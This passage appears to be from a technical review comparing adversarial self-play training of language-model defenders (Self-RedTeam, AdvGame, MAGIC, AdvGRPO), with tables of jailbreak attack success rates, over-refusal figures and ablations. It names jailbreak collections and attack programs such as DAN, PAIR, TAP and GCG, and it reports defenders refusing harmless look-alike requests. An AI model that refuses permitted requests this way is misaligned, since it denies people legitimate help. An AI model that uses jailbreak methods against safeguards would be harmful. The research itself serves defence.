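The attack success rate and the over-refusal rate also apply to very different numbers of requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a new defender cuts the attack success rate from 20% to 10% while raising over-refusal from 1% to 5%. Out of every 10,000 requests, it stops one more attack and refuses about 400 more harmless requests. Whether that is worth it depends on how much harm one successful attack does, which neither rate measures.

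## Comparing language models trained under the two kinds of score

The direct test of whether scoring matters is to train the same defender twice, once against a zero-sum attacker and once against a general-sum one. None of the papers on the systems compared here reports this test. Paulus and colleagues come closest by comparing their general-sum AdvGame with Self-RedTeam, whose contest score is zero-sum. AdvGame's defender was clearly safer, but the two systems differ in so many other ways that the result is weak evidence about the effect of scoring.

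### AdvGame against Self-RedTeam

Paulus and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam and AdvGame on the same two starting models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. For Qwen, they tested the Self-RedTeam model that Liu and colleagues had released, and for Llama they trained one themselves with the published code. Self-RedTeam was trained with the classifier WildGuard as its judge, while AdvGame used a general-purpose language model with 32 billion parameters in the Qwen runs and 70 billion in the Llama runs. GPT-4o judged the final tests, so neither method was evaluated by the judge used in its training.

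The table gives attack success rates in percent, and "original" means the model before adversarial training. The first four tests use fixed sets of attack prompts. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts shared online, and WildGuardTest is another safety benchmark. PAIR, TAP and GCG are attack programs that adapt to the model under test.

| Test | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
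|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 38.6 | 22.0 | 1.2 | 29.7 | 9.8 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
| TAP | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

AdvGame had the lower rate in 12 of the 14 comparisons, often by a wide margin. It also kept more of the models' general ability. On ArenaHard, a test of open-ended chat, the Qwen model's score rose from 55.5 to 61.3 with AdvGame and fell to 52.2 with Self-RedTeam.

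One of the two exceptions is DAN on Llama, where AdvGame's defender failed on 42.0% of prompts and Self-RedTeam's on 32.3%. Three other published defences, built on a very similar Llama model, failed on 1% or less. But all three refused more of WildJailbreak's harmless requests than AdvGame did.

The other exception is GCG on Qwen. GCG is a white-box attack, so it needs access to the model's parameters, and it often produces unreadable text. The gap of 1.9 points is about six of HarmBench's 320 test requests, so the two defenders are effectively tied, as they are on Llama. AdvGame's large lead disappears against this kind of attack. Paulus and colleagues expected this because their drift penalty keeps the training attacker close to natural language and they designed the defence for attacks that people can read.

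AdvGame's defenders also answered a smaller share than Self-RedTeam's of the WildJailbreak requests that look like attacks but are harmless. On Qwen the share fell from 100% to 98.4% with Self-RedTeam and 94.4% with AdvGame. On Llama it fell to 72.8% with Self-RedTeam and 69.9% with AdvGame. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming words in them, AdvGame's Llama model answered more than Self-RedTeam's, 88.0% against 75.6%, while the Qwen models were within two points of each other.

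### What else changed along with the score

AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in at least seven ways besides the attacker's score. Paulus and colleagues also trained a version of AdvGame with GRPO and describe it as the version closest to Self-RedTeam.

| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGame with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's contest score | Negative of the defender's | Own objective | Own objective |
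| Models | One, playing both roles | Two | Two |
| Judge | Yes-or-no labels | Comparisons of two texts | A number for each text |
| Learning algorithm | Policy gradient | Preference learning | Policy gradient |
| Averaging of model weights | No | Yes | No |
| Best reply to a harmful request | Refusal | Safe, related information | Safe, related information |
| Example answers mixed into training | Yes | No | No |
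| Computing budget | 4 GPUs for about 2 to 4 hours | 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours | 16 GPUs for up to 48 hours |

At the limit, AdvGame's budget is roughly 50 to 100 times Self-RedTeam's on the same kind of GPU.

AdvGame keeps a running average of each model's weights and uses the averaged models to write the attacks and replies that both sides train on. Each side therefore faces an opponent that changes more slowly than the opponent's latest network. Paulus and colleagues also keep the averaged defender as the final model.

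To see which parts mattered, they removed one at a time on Qwen. The table compares the resulting attack success rates (in percent) with Self-RedTeam's.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8 | 41.1 | 36.3 |
| AdvGame | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| AdvGame, attacker learns only the output format | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| AdvGame, judge scores each text separately | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
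| AdvGame, no weight averaging | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |
| AdvGame with GRPO | 14.9 | 22.3 | 31.7 |

Without averaging, AdvGame did worse on HarmBench and WildJailbreak than Self-RedTeam, a zero-sum system with one shared model. That version of AdvGame still had a general-sum score, separate models and pairwise judging, so those features together were not enough to beat Self-RedTeam.

The GRPO version beat Self-RedTeam by only 1.9 points on HarmBench and by 18.8 on WildJailbreak. The score can't account for all of these gains, since the GRPO version also has separate models, a different judge and a larger budget. It failed on 8.4% of HarmBench's undisguised harmful requests, compared with 3.8% for Self-RedTeam. On Llama, its attack success rates were very low, at 1.7% on HarmBench and 1.5% on WildJailbreak, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests that look like attacks.

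One also cannot add up the effects of the separate parts. Averaging helped AdvGame a great deal when the models learned from preferences, but with GRPO it raised the attack success rate from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. The benefit of general-sum scoring may depend just as much on the learning algorithm.

The run with the fixed attacker is the most informative about scoring because its attacker learned only to follow the output format and was not trained to elicit failures. The defender still ended up at 5.1% on HarmBench, almost the same as with a learning attacker. It kept about 97% of AdvGame's lead over Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and about 75% on WildJailbreak. Most of the lead must therefore come from things other than how AdvGame rewards its attacker.

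The attacker's score may still matter, because the run compares a general-sum attacker with one that doesn't learn to attack, and the dispute is over how it compares with a zero-sum attacker. If Paulus and colleagues are right that a zero-sum attacker learns to provoke gibberish, such an attacker could leave the defender worse off than a fixed one would.

The further runs in their appendix don't settle this either, because none of them changes only the attacker's reward.

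Chance could also explain some of the smaller differences. Paulus and colleagues give one result per version and do not report how much results vary between repeated runs. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a Qwen defender of the same size three times with their full method, and the standard deviation was 1.2 points on HarmBench and 5.4 on WildJailbreak. If the variation here is similar, a 1.9-point lead on HarmBench is weak evidence of a real difference.

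### Separate models with a zero-sum contest

MAGIC helps fill the gap because it combines separate models with a zero-sum contest. Wen and colleagues compared it with the released Self-RedTeam models, using Qwen3Guard as the judge. Qwen3Guard was also the judge in MAGIC's training, which may favour MAGIC. These are the attack success rates for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent.

| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
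|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 36.3 | 23.7 | 5.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.1 | 44.2 | 19.8 |
| DAN | 32.7 | 32.3 | 4.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 36.5 | 25.5 | 2.3 |

MAGIC's defender answered 96.8% of the harmless requests that look like attacks, while Self-RedTeam's answered 98.0%. MAGIC's loss of helpfulness was greater with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 58.3% to 7.6%, but also lowered the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, from 38.1% to 31.0%. Self-RedTeam raised that win rate to 42.5%.

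General-sum scoring can't explain MAGIC's lead, since both systems give the attacker and defender opposing contest scores. The lead could come from the separate models, the attacker's advance training on example rewrites, the different judge or the alternating updates. In ablations by Wen and colleagues, freezing the pre-trained attacker had mixed effects. The defender failed on 12.7% of WildJailbreak's attacks, fewer than with the full method, but it answered fewer harmless requests and its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.2% to 23.5%.

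No paper tests MAGIC and AdvGame side by side, but they can be roughly compared because the two papers' scores for the original Qwen model are within five points of each other on all four benchmarks. Both methods cut the HarmBench rate by 85%. AdvGame cut the WildJailbreak rate by 88% and the DAN rate by 72%, while MAGIC cut them by 72% and 87%. The zero-sum contest between separate models thus achieved reductions of about the same size as the general-sum game, although the two papers used different judges.

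The results depend heavily on the judge. Wen and colleagues used two judges to score responses to the same 320 plain HarmBench requests. The two judges gave the original model nearly the same failure rate, 25.0% with Qwen3Guard and 25.6% with GPT-4o. But Self-RedTeam's defender failed on 4.7% according to Qwen3Guard and 19.4% according to GPT-4o, and MAGIC's on 1.9% and 13.4%. MAGIC's training on Qwen3Guard's verdicts can't fully explain the gap between judges, because Self-RedTeam trained on WildGuard's and its gap was at least as large. With GPT-4o as the judge, MAGIC still did better than Self-RedTeam under attack programs, but by a smaller margin, for example 25.3% against 31.9% with PAIR.

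AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in June 2026, is a later example of separate players with opposed scores for harm. After training against an attacker of the same size, its Qwen2.5-7B defender had attack success rates of 8.1% on HarmBench and 31.7% on WildJailbreak. Training against a 14-billion-parameter attacker lowered these rates to 4.7% and 21.2% with no change in scoring, but the share of harmless look-alike requests that the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%. AdvGRPO also shows that GRPO can produce a strong defender in this kind of game, so the weaker results of AdvGame's GRPO version may be partly due to its particular set-up.

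### The same model in four papers

All four papers tested the original Qwen2.5-7B model, but their measurements differ. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the model answered, all in percent.

| Paper | Judge in the tests | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | WildGuard, in part | 27.8 | 86.4 | 39.0 | 30.3 | 94.8 |
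| Paulus and colleagues | GPT-4o | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 38.6 | 82.4 |
| Wen and colleagues | Qwen3Guard | 36.3 | 70.1 | 32.7 | 36.5 | 94.0 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Each benchmark's recommended classifier | 18.8 | 85.9 | 39.3 | 23.7 | 95.6 |

These gaps are as large as many of the effects in dispute, so a reader should compare each trained model only with the original model in the same paper. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that AdvGRPO answers 95.6% of XSTest questions, against 82.8% for Self-RedTeam and 81.2% for AdvGame, two figures they copied from Paulus and colleagues. But their original model also scored 95.6%, and AdvGame's score is only 1.2 points below its starting figure, so neither AdvGRPO nor AdvGame changed much on this test. On HarmBench, AdvGRPO's best result equals AdvGame's 4.7%, but AdvGame started from a measured 31.6% and AdvGRPO from 18.8%.

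Results for the Self-RedTeam baseline also vary between groups. Liu and colleagues found that Self-RedTeam reduced the Qwen model's failures on DAN from 39.0% to 22.2%. The other two groups tested the released model and found almost no reduction.

Paulus and colleagues had to retrain the Self-RedTeam baseline on Llama, and their copy had a lower attack success rate on WildJailbreak than the one Liu and colleagues describe (11.5% compared with 21.4%) but answered fewer of the harmless look-alikes (72.8% compared with 93.6%). Its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 29.9% to 13.1%, while Liu and colleagues reported a drop of about three points. In Liu and colleagues' own experiments, leaving out the example answers caused a similar drop on a larger Qwen model, from 36.9% to 21.0%, so the retrained baseline may have lacked them. If it did, the Llama comparison understates how useful Self-RedTeam is.

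### The missing experiment

A clean test would cross the two design choices that the existing comparison changes together.

| | One model plays both roles | Separate models |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker earns the negative of the defender's contest score | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC |
| Attacker has its own objective | None of these systems | AdvGame |

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame sit in opposite corners. Write $y$ for a defender's attack success rate, with Z for a zero-sum contest, G for general-sum, 1 for one shared model and 2 for separate models. Even if everything else were equal, the difference between the two systems would be

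$$y_{G2} - y_{Z1} = (y_{Z2} - y_{Z1}) + (y_{G2} - y_{Z2})$$

The first bracket is the effect of separating the models, and the second is the effect of the score. Splitting the total requires $y_{Z2}$, a zero-sum run with separate models and otherwise identical settings. MAGIC can't supply it, because its judge, learning algorithm and starting attacker all differ from AdvGame's. The smallest useful experiment would be to rerun AdvGame with the attacker's preferences inverted, so that the attacker prefers the request whose reply the defender's judge ranks lower. Running all four combinations of scoring and model sharing would also show whether scoring matters more for a shared model, where opposed rewards can make the two roles' gradients conflict.

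Everything else would have to be the same in all four, including the starting model, seed requests, judge, learning algorithm, weight averaging, example answers and GPU hours. The defender's reward must also be identical, and it must penalise gibberish, or the experiment could not settle the disagreement. An attack that changes the seed's intent should not count under either score.

Repeated runs are essential. Five runs of each combination would make 20 in total, ten for each kind of score. If results vary between runs as much as AdvGRPO's did on WildJailbreak, the standard error of the difference between the two kinds would be about $5.4\sqrt{2/10} \approx 2.4$ points. An experiment of that size could detect an effect of five points or more but would probably miss a smaller one.

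The researchers would freeze each defender and train new attackers against it, from several starting points and with equal computing budgets. They should reward some attackers for drawing out harmful replies and others for causing any failure, since a defender trained under one score may be weak against attackers that pursue the other. They would also test each defender on outside attack programs and a set of ordinary requests, using a judge that played no part in training.

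The researchers should also record what share of the defender's responses are gibberish during training. If Paulus and colleagues are right, that share should rise under the zero-sum score, and the defender should end up less robust. If the gibberish soon disappears and the defenders still differ, something else is causing the difference.
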